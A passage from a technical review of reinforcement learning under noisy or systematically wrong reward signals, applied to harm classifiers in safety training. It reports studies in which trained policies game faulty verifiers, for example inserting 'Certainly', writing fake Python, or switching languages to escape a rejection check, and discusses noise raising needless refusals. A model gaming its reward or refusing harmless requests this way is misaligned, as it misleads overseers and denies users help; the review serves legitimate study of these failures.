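The sign of J determined whether the model improved or got worse, as the equation predicts. The noisy runs with J above zero all improved but ended below the clean one, which is consistent with slower learning over a fixed number of steps. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up. Answer length may have contributed to the collapse at a J of only −0.1. The training software gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, and Rad and colleagues suspect that this lowered the effective J as the model got worse.

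Of the two graders with a J of 0.3, the one that never rejects good answers did worse. Rad and colleagues read the difference as support for their late-time result, but that result favours the grader that did worse. These runs never got near the late stage, since about 85% of answers were still wrong at the end. Early in training, the equation favours the other grader, which never rewards wrong answers. When most answers are wrong, that grader gives out few rewards, so each one carries a large advantage. At the model's starting accuracy and with groups of eight, learning should be about 25% faster with it, which fits the observed order.

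Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found far more tolerance for noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the baseline. They used no KL penalty, and they flipped rewards for all four answers to a question together. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, against 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, training failed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B still learned at 40%, though more slowly. But the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and in theory training should only slow down.

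El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each answer's reward independently and trained five small models with the variant of GRPO that skips the division. The models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with training on clean rewards. The largest loss came at a J of 0.1, but losses varied widely between models even at the same J.

| Model | Test | Clean rewards | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
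|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from what the experimenters flipped. Lv and colleagues expected flipping individual answers to do less harm than flipping whole questions, because it would only make the rewards sparser. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two on a set of short Python problems and found the opposite. At a flip rate of 10%, Qwen3-8B ended with an average score of 0.883 when they flipped whole questions and 0.863 when they flipped individual answers, compared with 0.884 without flips. For GLM4-9B, the scores were 0.895, 0.835 and 0.884 respectively.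 They ran the individual-answer setting only once or twice per model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The algebra supports the finding. Flipping every reward in a group exactly reverses the sign of each advantage, so if groups are flipped at rate e, the average advantage is 1−2e times the clean one. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong still has equal rewards after the flip, so it still produces no gradient. Flipping just one reward in such a group makes the rewards unequal, and the policy trains on that difference.

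This matters a lot when harm is rare. In the running example, 99.2% of groups contain no harmful response, so a perfect classifier would produce no gradient in them. Flipping every label in such a group would still produce none. But a harm classifier labels each response separately, and its false positives create a gradient in about 8% of these groups. Lv and colleagues therefore measured tolerance to an unusually mild form of noise.

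The training set-up also affects the results. El Mansouri and colleagues turned off ratio clipping in their main runs. In a separate 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, a standard form of clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 to 7 points, so unstable updates probably caused some of the accuracy loss in the main runs. They also trained for a fixed ten epochs with a KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the original model. A weaker reward signal counters that pull less, so the policy settles at a worse point, and longer training can't fully make up for it. Rad and colleagues and Lv and colleagues used no penalty.

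Differences between models are harder to explain. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama-3.1-8B's failure to weak reasoning before training, and conclude that only models with strong reasoning tolerate noise. That does not fit easily with the results of El Mansouri and colleagues, in which Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing at a J of 0.3 and Qwen3-4B lost 27 points. The models, tests and algorithms differ, so neither result refutes the other, but J alone isn't enough to predict how much a particular model will lose. Evidence on other model families is thin. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

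Gains on mathematics tests may also require little accurate reward. When Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for using phrases such as "we know that", without checking any answers, it still peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500. If training mainly has to elicit reasoning that a model can already do, the model will look robust to noise. Harm reduction may need more accurate reward, since the policy has to learn which of its responses are harmful.

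### Graders with natural errors

J predicts the effects of real graders' errors less well than those of injected errors. El Mansouri and colleagues trained two policies against each of two reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. The first reward model rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.59. The second rejected 32% and accepted 22%, for a J of 0.46. Both policies ended up less accurate with the first model, although its higher J should have made them more accurate if the errors were random. Qwen3-0.6B reached 70.9% accuracy with the first model and 72.6% with the second, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% and 64.0%.

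El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates partly on correct answers that they had altered to make them wrong. A policy makes different mistakes, so these rates may be misleading. The errors may also depend on some property of the answers instead of being random. Either way, the grader that rejected more good answers did worse, and it corresponds to a harm classifier with many false positives.

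Lv and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary chatbot training, with open-ended questions and reward models of 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. The policy trained with the 85% model was only slightly better than the one trained with the 75% model, with a net win rate of 4%. The 65% model produced a clearly worse policy. That reward model's scores also clustered around the middle of the scale, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its errors from the effect of its weaker contrasts between good and bad responses.

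### From common mistakes to rare harm

The random-flip experiments all began with many bad responses. At the start, about 87% of answers were wrong for Rad and colleagues, and 95% for Lv and colleagues. Training had to make a fairly rare good behaviour common, whereas late safety training has to make a rare bad behaviour even rarer. Even the best policies got far more than 1 in 1,000 answers wrong on new problems, so none of the experiments tested the late stage that the equation describes.

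The flips were also more random than a classifier's errors can be. Plesner and colleagues, for example, drew new flips each time a problem came up, so a correct answer that lost its reward once would usually earn it the next time. A typical classifier gives the same text the same label every time. Its errors act like random ones only while they have no pattern that the policy can learn from the responses it samples.

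The direction of the average update should still carry over to rare harms, because the identity with J holds at any prevalence, but the accuracy losses should not. Comparing experiments by J makes the rare-harm case look much easier than it is. The correlation between the observed and the true reward better indicates how much noise the policy has to average out. In the running example it is 0.27. If half of all answers were correct, flipping about 36% of the rewards at random would bring the correlation that low. That is between the 30% at which Llama-3.1-8B failed and the 40% that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. At a prevalence of 0.01%, with the same classifier and the same J of 0.89, the equivalent flip rate is about 46%, close to the 50% at which the rewards carry no information.

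## What does training on pure noise change?

Suppose training has removed every harmful response, and the classifier from the running example keeps flagging 1% of the harmless ones at random. The flags then carry no information about the text, but every group with both flagged and unflagged responses still produces a gradient.

On average, these gradients cancel. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, and a random flag is equally likely to fall on any response, so the expected advantage A of every response is zero. Because A is also independent of the text, the expected update is

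$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)] = 0$$

Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on random rewards, and its behaviour changed a great deal. The formula leaves out ratio clipping and the chance pattern of flags in a finite sample, both of which can change the policy.

### A random walk

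In the running example, the signal from correct flags eventually outgrew the random movement from false ones. When the harm signal is pure noise, there are no correct flags, so only the random movement is left.

Noise changes some behaviors faster than others. In the earlier model with two possible responses, where p is now the probability of refusing, a refusal moves the logit by A(1−p) and the other response moves it by −Ap. The average change is zero, and the variance is proportional to p(1−p), so it is about 25 times larger when the policy refuses half the time than when it refuses 1% of the time. Noise therefore mostly changes what the policy does on prompts where both responses are reasonably likely. If the policy drifts close to always or never refusing, it then moves only slowly.

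Rare flags also cause less wandering than frequent ones. Whenever the rewards in a group differ, the squared advantages add up to the group size, so the amount of noise depends on how many groups have unequal rewards. With groups of eight, rewards differ in 7.7% of groups at a 1% flag rate and in 99.2% if a coin toss decides each reward. At the 1% rate, the policy would therefore need about 13 times as many rounds to wander equally far. The real difference is probably smaller, because the widely used Adam optimizer takes relatively larger steps when recent gradients have been small.

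### How clipping gives noise a direction

Training software often makes several updates from one batch of responses, so by the later updates the policy's probabilities have changed since the responses were sampled. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. With the common clipping limit ε = 0.2, a positive advantage has no effect once R is above 1.2, and a negative advantage has no effect once R is below 0.8.

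Between those limits, random positive and negative pushes cancel. Above 1.2 only the negative pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the positive ones. Shao and colleagues derive the expected gradient that results:

$$\mu\;\mathbb{E}[\,s(R)\,\nabla_\theta R\,],\qquad s(R)=\begin{cases}+1 & R<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & 1-\varepsilon\le R\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -1 & R>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

Here μ is the average of the positive part of the advantage. In the formula, clipping pulls probabilities back towards their values at sampling time, but unevenly. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.02 hits the upper limit at 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

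Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in terms of entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choice of the next token is:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain. Language models usually give one token most of the probability. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its top token a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions. Such a token rarely reaches either clipping limit, so clipping mainly affects the unlikely alternatives. The upper limit stops them from gaining probability, which lowers entropy, and the lower limit stops them from losing it, which raises entropy.

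With both limits at 0.2, the upper one had the larger effect, and random rewards lowered the entropy of the model's output, making it more predictable. Park and colleagues found this drop in entropy in small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, although they used tighter limits for OLMo. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 did not prevent the drop in the Qwen model. Entropy hardly changed in a model with random initial weights, which initially gives all tokens similar probabilities.

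Without clipping, noise can have the opposite effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that for a choice between two options, entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 82% and rises if the probability is higher. Unclipped noise therefore tends to weaken a preference that is already very strong. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, entropy rose without clipping and fell with it.

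### The random-reward experiments

Shao and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO, using 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty. In their main experiment, each answer had a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training, even though it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. During training on random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. With correct rewards it also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Even if most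 of the rewarded answers happened to be right, that would not explain the improvement, because the same would be true of the penalized answers and the two effects would cancel.

Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" gave much of the benefit without any training, raising its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

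Random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. The Llama models had no useful coding habit to strengthen. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers without code. Random rewards did not reliably help Qwen models either. Qwen2.5-3B barely improved when Rad and colleagues trained it with a J of zero.

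Most of these rewards were far more balanced than a harm classifier's. However, Shao and colleagues also tried a reward probability of 0.001, which is more lopsided than a 1% flag rate. With 64 problems per step, only one answer per batch got a reward on average. Accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points, so noise can have a substantial effect even when feedback is rare.

But the rare event in that run was a reward, whereas for a harm classifier it is a penalty. If one answer in a group of 16 is rewarded, it has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. A single flag reverses both signs. The closest test to rare penalties rewarded responses at random with probability 0.7, which is equivalent to flagging 30% of them. Accuracy rose in that run too, and Park and colleagues found that entropy fell at the same setting. None of these experiments used penalties as rare as 1%.

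### Is clipping responsible for the gains?

To test their explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. One was to switch it off in the code, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced a single update, which left no time for the probabilities to shift. None gave a robust improvement, and the coding habit stopped growing. But the runs with changed batch sizes also had only an eighth as many updates, which could by itself explain why little happened. With clipping switched off in the code, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs improved a lot.

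In 2025, Shao and colleagues conjectured that clipping explains the gains from training on pure noise. In the abstract of their 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and add that these gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with closely matched settings and found the reverse. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective was typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The conflicting accuracy results are harder to dismiss than this calculation. The unclipped part averages out under random rewards, while even a small consistent push would accumulate, so the correction could still matter despite its size.

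The two groups disagree about how training on noise affects accuracy, but both found that clipping makes the policy's likely outputs even more likely. Whether this helps depends on what those outputs are. When the question is about harm classifiers, the change in the policy's outputs matters more than the mathematics scores.

### Memorized answers and weak baselines

Another explanation is contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before the experiment. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their opening part, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random and other uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

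Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a harder competition, fit this explanation. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended, gains from rewards other than the correct ones ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, each year's competition has only 30 problems, and the 2025 problems may have been less like those the model could already solve.

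Chen and colleagues argue against contamination as the explanation because random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed as training became unstable. This is weak evidence, since they say that both its base model and its teacher showed signs of contamination on the same test. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, and memorized answers cannot explain those gains.

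Some of the original gain may also reflect a low starting score, which depends heavily on the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one given a few worked examples in its prompt. In Shao and colleagues' own tests, placing a paragraph of meaningless "lorem ipsum" text before the problem raised the untrained model's accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%, 2 points below its score after random-reward training.

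### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already get most answers right. On past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B only wandered, while two stronger models improved early in training. Their theory counts how much advantage random rewards take away from correct answers. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

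In a group of 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when either 4 or 12 are, so a stronger model does not necessarily have a smaller loss. The loss also equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given the correct answers, so their expected total advantage under random rewards is zero, however strong the model is. The theory can help explain why some runs are steadier than others, but it gives no reason to expect random rewards to favour correct answers on average.

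Mao and colleagues tested whether the difference lies in the answers or in the model that learns from them. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one after another 5 billion tokens of more selective text. Each version wrote a set of answers to arithmetic problems. They then trained each version on each set, with the same random rewards, for 500 updates, and did 16 runs for each combination.

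| Version that wrote the answers | Version that learned | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from exactly the same answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to be rewarded cannot explain the difference. Something in the model's existing abilities must matter too. The best runs also did far better than the average (the average gain was 4.5 points, and the best result was 80%), so chance had a big influence on where each run ended up.

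In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens, so that no answer could be right. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, one of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. Apparently the instruction was enough to bring out a way of answering that training could then strengthen. Gupta and Joshi still regard the cause of these gains as an open question.

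### What noise might do to a cautious model

All these experiments measured mathematical accuracy, entropy or the use of code, and none measured refusals. Applying them to safety training is therefore inference.

A safety-trained model already tends to refuse, add warnings and recommend a professional. If clipped training on random flags strengthens whatever is already likely, its effect should differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the model refuses 70% of the time when asked which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and 10% of the time when asked how to sharpen a knife. Noise would tend to push the first figure up and the second down. The overall refusal rate could go either way, depending on how many prompts the model already usually refuses. If the training pool is full of alarming but harmless questions, the rate might well rise, even though refusals and answers are equally likely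 to be flagged.

The random-token experiment suggests that training could make a model more cautious even on prompts where nothing harmful is possible. If an instruction to do mathematics is enough to bring out a mathematical style, alarming words in a prompt may bring out warnings, which training can then strengthen.

The effect may be smaller or different in other runs. When flags are rare, the strong updates push probabilities down, so the lower clipping limit, which raises entropy, may apply more often than it did in the published runs. If the software makes only one update per batch, clipping never acts and only the random walk remains. Models that have already had a lot of reinforcement learning may also have less room to change. Shao and colleagues found that three such models barely improved with nearly all the rewards they tried, though the models' behavior could have changed without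 affecting accuracy.

Shao and colleagues recommend random rewards as a baseline for new training methods, and the same comparison would work here. A developer could replace the harm classifier with a random number generator that flags 1% of responses, train with several seeds, and compare refusal rates on the same prompts before and after. If refusals rose on the same prompts in every run, the training algorithm would be strengthening existing caution without a harm signal. If they rose in some runs and fell in others, the cause would more likely be a random walk.

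## What does the policy learn if the errors follow a feature of the text?

If the classifier's errors are random, the policy can get fewer flags only by producing less harm. If the errors follow a feature of the text, such as a word, a topic, a format or a dialect, the policy can also get fewer flags by avoiding that feature. The updates gradually suppress anything that appears more often in flagged responses than in unflagged ones, so nothing in the training has to identify the feature.

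Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive a general form of this effect. Suppose the policy gives each response y a score s(y), with higher scores meaning higher probabilities, and let φ(y) be a list of numbers that describes the features of y. When training follows the average gradient, the score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}s(y)=\pi(y)\,A(y)\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

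The sum covers every other response z, weighted by its probability π(z), its advantage A(z) and the features it shares with y. Any one full-length response is too improbable for its term to matter much, but many responses can share a feature, and their terms add up if their advantages are low on average. Random errors give every harmless response the same average advantage, so they don't favour one harmless style over another.

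Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong rewards make little difference if they affect only responses that are improbable enough at the start of training. Their proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, but they still suggest that a classifier's mistakes about text the policy almost never produces are fairly safe, even if they look bad in a test set.

### The push against a harmless feature

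Suppose the false positives in the running example follow a harmless feature that appears in 5% of responses. The classifier flags 15% of the harmless responses that have the feature and 0.26% of those that don't. The overall false positive rate is still about 1% (0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.26%), so J, precision and the flag rate don't change. But of the roughly 1,090 flags in 100,000 responses, about 750 now fall on harmless text with the feature and 90 on harmful text.

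In the two-response model of Rad and colleagues, the average update to a behaviour's log-odds is p(1−p) times the gap in average advantage between responses with and without the behaviour, where p is the share of responses that show it. The next table treats the feature and harm as two separate behaviours. GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales both updates equally, so they can be compared using the gap in reward instead of the gap in advantage.

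| Behaviour | Share of responses | Flag rate with it | Flag rate without it | Push against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless feature, systematic errors | 5% | 15% | 0.26% | 0.0070 |
| Harmless feature, random errors | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Harm | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 0.0009 |

Training pushes about eight times as hard against the feature as against harm. A harmful response loses six times as much reward on average as a response with the feature, but responses with the feature are fifty times as common.

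If both behaviours follow Rad and colleagues' equation over time, harm will have fallen by only 11% when the feature has halved. The flag rate will have fallen by 35%, so a developer who used it to track harm would overestimate the reduction about threefold. When the feature has fallen from 5% to 0.5% of responses, harm will have fallen by about half.

Whether the push against harm or the push against the feature is larger depends on how common each behaviour is. If the feature appears in 5% of responses, the push against harm is larger when more than about 0.8% of responses are harmful. As harm becomes rarer during training, the policy can therefore go from learning mostly safety to learning mostly avoidance of the feature, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. When 0.1% of responses are harmful, the feature has to appear in at least 0.6% of responses for the push against it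 to be larger.

The feature also has to vary between responses to the same prompt, because GRPO compares only those. Suppose it appears in half the responses to 10% of prompts and nowhere else. It still appears in 5% of all responses, but the average of p(1−p) over prompts falls from 0.0475 to 0.025, which roughly halves the push. If it appears in every response to 5% of prompts and in no others, the push disappears. This would happen with a topic that any answer to the prompt must mention. The policy could then avoid the flags only by declining to answer or changing the subject.

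Experiments with faulty judges support multiplying a behaviour's frequency by the judge's error rate on it to predict which error a policy will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems against several language-model judges that wrongly accepted certain kinds of answer. Before each run, they measured how often the policy produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. The policy learned to exploit an error in 12 of 36 runs, and in all 12 the first error it exploited was the one with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first exploited error in only 6. Wrongly accepting an answer corresponds to a harm classifier missing harm. However, Lyu and colleagues had first fine-tuned the policy to produce such answers more often, so the experiments don't show how often a policy would learn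 to exploit a harm classifier's errors.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic verifier errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four responses to each of 64 new problems. With a perfect verifier, the average reward rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

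They then planted one error at a time in the verifier. The second column below describes each error in the terms used for harm classifiers. The percentages are the share of correct attempts on 500 new problems after training.

| Planted error | Harm-classifier equivalent | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Perfect classifier | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | Random false positives | 84.1% | 80.0% |
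| Rejects correct answers with a certain formula marker | Systematic false positives | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without that marker | Systematic false positives | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers at random | Random missed harm | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rewards wrong answers within 10% of the right one | Systematic missed harm | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | Systematic missed harm | 64.3% | 54.3% |
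| Rewards any answer containing "python" | Systematic missed harm | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly than with a perfect verifier but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it levels off lower, and in a collapse it falls, sometimes to almost zero. Random errors and systematic rejections caused delays, while systematic wrong rewards caused plateaus or collapse. The pattern held with two other training algorithms, over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the label "delay" fits some of the OLMo runs poorly, because they were still 9 to 14 points behind when training stopped.

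For OLMo, rejecting half of the correct answers at random did far more damage than rejecting every correct answer that contained the marker. The policy couldn't avoid the random rejections, so they weakened its reward throughout training, but once it wrote its formulas without the marker, it escaped the systematic ones and got accurate rewards.

Egashira and colleagues went further and tested a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but the rejection rate soon fell because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo changed its English in ways that made the language-detection software misclassify it. Accuracy then rose, though later than in the other runs.

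Egashira and colleagues measured only whether the answers were correct, so by their measure this was only a delay. Someone who asked a question in English and got a reply in Chinese would probably call it a failure. For a harm classifier, this kind of side effect is the main concern, because the share of harmful responses could fall on schedule while the policy abandoned a style, format or subject that its users wanted.

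### Why some wrong rewards cause collapse

The results for "Certainly" and "python" differ because only "python" changed how the policy solved problems. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of an otherwise normal and mostly correct solution. Nearly every response then got full reward, so the rewards stopped varying and accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the policy began to write Python-like code, which it could not run, and to make up the output. The error rewarded this way of answering even though it usually gave the wrong result.

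To put a number on the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t. They take the responses y that contain the pattern and average the advantages A*(y) that a perfect verifier would have given them:

$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y)\mid y\text{ contains }t\big]$$

C(t) is positive if responses with the pattern are better than average and negative if they are worse. About 60 OLMo policies were then trained, each with a verifier that rewarded any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of responses. Four of the phrases illustrate the range of results.

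| Rewarded phrase | Initial share of responses | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more frequent along with correct answers, and the true reward levelled off. When a common phrase had a negative conditional advantage, the policy collapsed. With "reason step by", it ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage did no damage, because learning to solve the problems made the phrase rarer still before the wrong reward could have much effect. The error that had ruined the other two models had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" during training.

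The verifier's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the policy's final accuracy. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, made fewer mistakes than one that accepted both. The policy trained with it still ended up less accurate, probably because the one-sided errors taught it to overestimate or underestimate.

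How consistently the verifier made the error did matter. When the verifier rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy stopped using the trick and learned almost normally.

Wang, Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern outside arithmetic in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on health questions and on instruction-following tasks, with a language-model judge that gave a bonus for one of four irrelevant features. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. On both tasks, it did so sooner when the feature had accompanied good answers more often early in training. On the health questions, this took 68 steps for the feature most associated with good answers and 460 for the least associated.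 Wang and colleagues suggest that the features in the other two combinations were too rare for the policy to discover in time. These results agree with the arithmetic ones, but six successful runs are too few to establish a general rule.

### How far arithmetic resembles safety training

When harm is rare, the arithmetic results are a poor basis for concluding that false positives are a minor concern or that missed harm is a serious one.

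In the arithmetic task, the policy received reward only if it also got the sum right, so it had to keep or learn the ability to add, whatever else it changed to avoid the rejections. Under a harm penalty, the policy can drop a topic, give vaguer answers or refuse without losing reward, because nearly every response is already harmless.

If anything, correct flags probably discourage the feature too. A classifier often flags a harmless feature because it is more common in harmful text. Suppose 0.5% of responses with the feature are harmful, compared with 0.1% overall. With large groups, a perfect harm classifier would then give the feature a conditional advantage of about −0.13, so even perfect rewards would discourage it slightly.

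A helpfulness reward can keep the policy from dropping a feature that the harm classifier wrongly penalizes, but only if the feature makes answers noticeably better. In the worked example, the feature lowers the reward by about 0.15 on average. To cancel that, a helpfulness score on the same scale would have to be at least 0.15 higher for responses with the feature. Exact doses in an answer about medicines might raise the score that much, but a turn of phrase or a joke probably would not.

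Shang and colleagues prove that wrongly giving a low reward to a mediocre answer can speed up learning, because training otherwise tends to settle on mediocre answers that are already common. A false positive could help in this way if it penalised a bland answer when a better one was available. But this requires a reward that distinguishes good answers from mediocre ones. With a harm penalty alone, every harmless answer should get the same full reward, so the policy has nothing better to move towards.

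Plateaus and collapse, however, should be less of a threat when harm is rare. At the start of the arithmetic runs, the average reward was about 0.2, so a wrongly rewarded answer scored 0.8 above average. In the running example, the average reward is 0.989, so a harmful response that the classifier misses scores only 0.011 above average. Unflagged harmless responses score the same, so training doesn't favor the harmful response over them. Missed harmful responses are also much rarer than the phrases that caused collapse.

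Missed harm can still persist or grow in less extreme conditions. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, where 40% of prompts were harmful, the errors of the judge, Jev, were clearly systematic. Another guard model also missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, compared with about 3 expected if the errors were independent. When the reward was a probability, confidently missed harm became rarer in all 11 runs but usually fell more slowly than the harm Jev caught. In one run it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. With a yes/no reward, it rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. Those runs also penalized refusals on ordinary prompts, which may have made the policy answer harmful ones more often.

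The amounts are uncertain because the labels came from another guard model. Two people checked a sample of responses from the probability-reward runs. Of those that this guard had marked as unsafe or controversial but Jev had confidently passed, only 13.3% were harmful according to the annotators' final labels. The two annotators often disagreed.

Arithmetic and safety training also differ in what happens when the errors stop. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a perfect one. When they used the perfect one every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept the habit that the faulty verifier had rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

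The same reasoning suggests that a perfect harm classifier would not restore a harmless feature that an earlier, flawed classifier had trained out of the policy. The reward would be the same with or without the feature, so training would not move the policy towards or away from it. A developer who corrects the classifier halfway through a run can stop the damage, but undoing it requires a reward for the missing feature or a term that pulls the policy back towards the original model.

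### Does the error rate still matter?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong rewards that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger either lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. They treat wrongly rejected answers separately, as a loss of learning signal that policies often work around. In safety training, a policy would lose harmless features by working around the errors in this way. They also say that their evidence is strong only in a narrow range of settings, and that no theory yet describes how GRPO behaves when errors depend on the response.

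*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as learned monitors of similar accuracy.

An error can be systematic and still give the policy nothing general to learn. For *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with a widely used set of programming tests that always accepts certain wrong programs. Five runs used these tests, and five used a much larger set. After 400 steps, the two groups' scores on new problems differed by only 0.2 percentage points, and the share of wrong programs that earned a reward had not grown. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. A policy can't learn a general habit from mistakes that have nothing in common, so the false positives to worry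 about in a harm classifier are those that share a feature across many prompts.

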